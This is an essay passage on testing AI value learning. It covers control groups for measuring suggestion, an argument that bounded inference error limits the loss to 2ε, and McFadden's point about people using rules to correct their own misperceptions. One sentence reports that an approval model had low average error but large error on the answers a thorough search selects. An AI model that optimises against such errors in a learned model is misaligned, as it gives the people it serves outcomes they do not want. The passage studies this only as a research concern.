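A control group would help to measure how often people agree with a system's inferences about them because of suggestion. Suppose researchers tell 100 people what the system inferred about them, and tell another 100 something equally plausible that the system did not infer, with equally good arguments. If 80 people in the first group agree and 65 in the second, suggestion could account for most of the agreement, and the inference adds only 15 percentage points. Researchers could also ask people for their views before they hear anything, and again some months later.

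A large and lasting difference would be evidence that people recognise the inferred values as their own. No simulation can provide that evidence. But the people could still all share a blind spot, such as assuming that choices are rational. Their values may also be unsettled. A reader of *Future directions for ambitious value learning* wondered whether an AI system could treat what it learns as "interim" values, held while people are still working out what they want. The same reader said that AI systems protecting their users from manipulation by other AI systems would have to distinguish manipulation from good-faith discussion, which the reader thought nearly as hard as being actively helpful. Researchers would need to draw the same distinction when deciding which arguments each group should hear.

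With the system's help, players in Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander study agreed more strongly that the spacecraft carried out their intended actions. But the question was about key presses in a game with an assigned goal, so the result isn't enough to show a partial solution.

### Whether bounded error is enough

A system that failed some of these tests might still be useful. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* describes several approaches that would probably not find a person's true utility function but might find one that is good enough.

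A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose the inferred value of every option is within 3 of its true value, and the system picks an option with an inferred value of 10 over another with 8. At worst, the true values are 7 and 11, so the person loses 4. In general, if no inferred value is wrong by more than ε, picking the option with the highest inferred value loses at most 2ε, however many options there are. If the person would usually lose more than that through their own mistakes, the system is worth having.

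People may also keep many of their own errors small. McFadden gives the example of a map of Bordeaux wine country on which an optical illusion makes one village look closer than another. Travellers learn to add up the distances on the map instead of trusting their eyes. He thinks models of simple self-interest are often approximately right because people adopt such rules, even though they don't reason as the models assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* reaches a similar conclusion about people who are learning from experience, since an observer can find their best action without finding out how much they value it.

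However, the calculation requires a limit on the error for every option the system could choose, and most tests measure the average error. The approval model had an average error of 0.01, but an error of 11 on the answers that a thorough search would select. McFadden also notes that people's perceptions are least reliable when they choose among unfamiliar options, which is when they would most want help.

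Designers could restrict a system to familiar options and have it ask permission for anything else. But *Future directions for ambitious value learning* argues that if careful systems do no better than people, economic incentives will probably lead someone to use unsafe ones that do. The case for bounded error is therefore strongest for tasks like route planning, where every option consists of roads that engineers can inspect. It is much weaker for redesigning a city, because the system would choose among plans nobody has lived with, and testers would have no true values to compare with its estimates.
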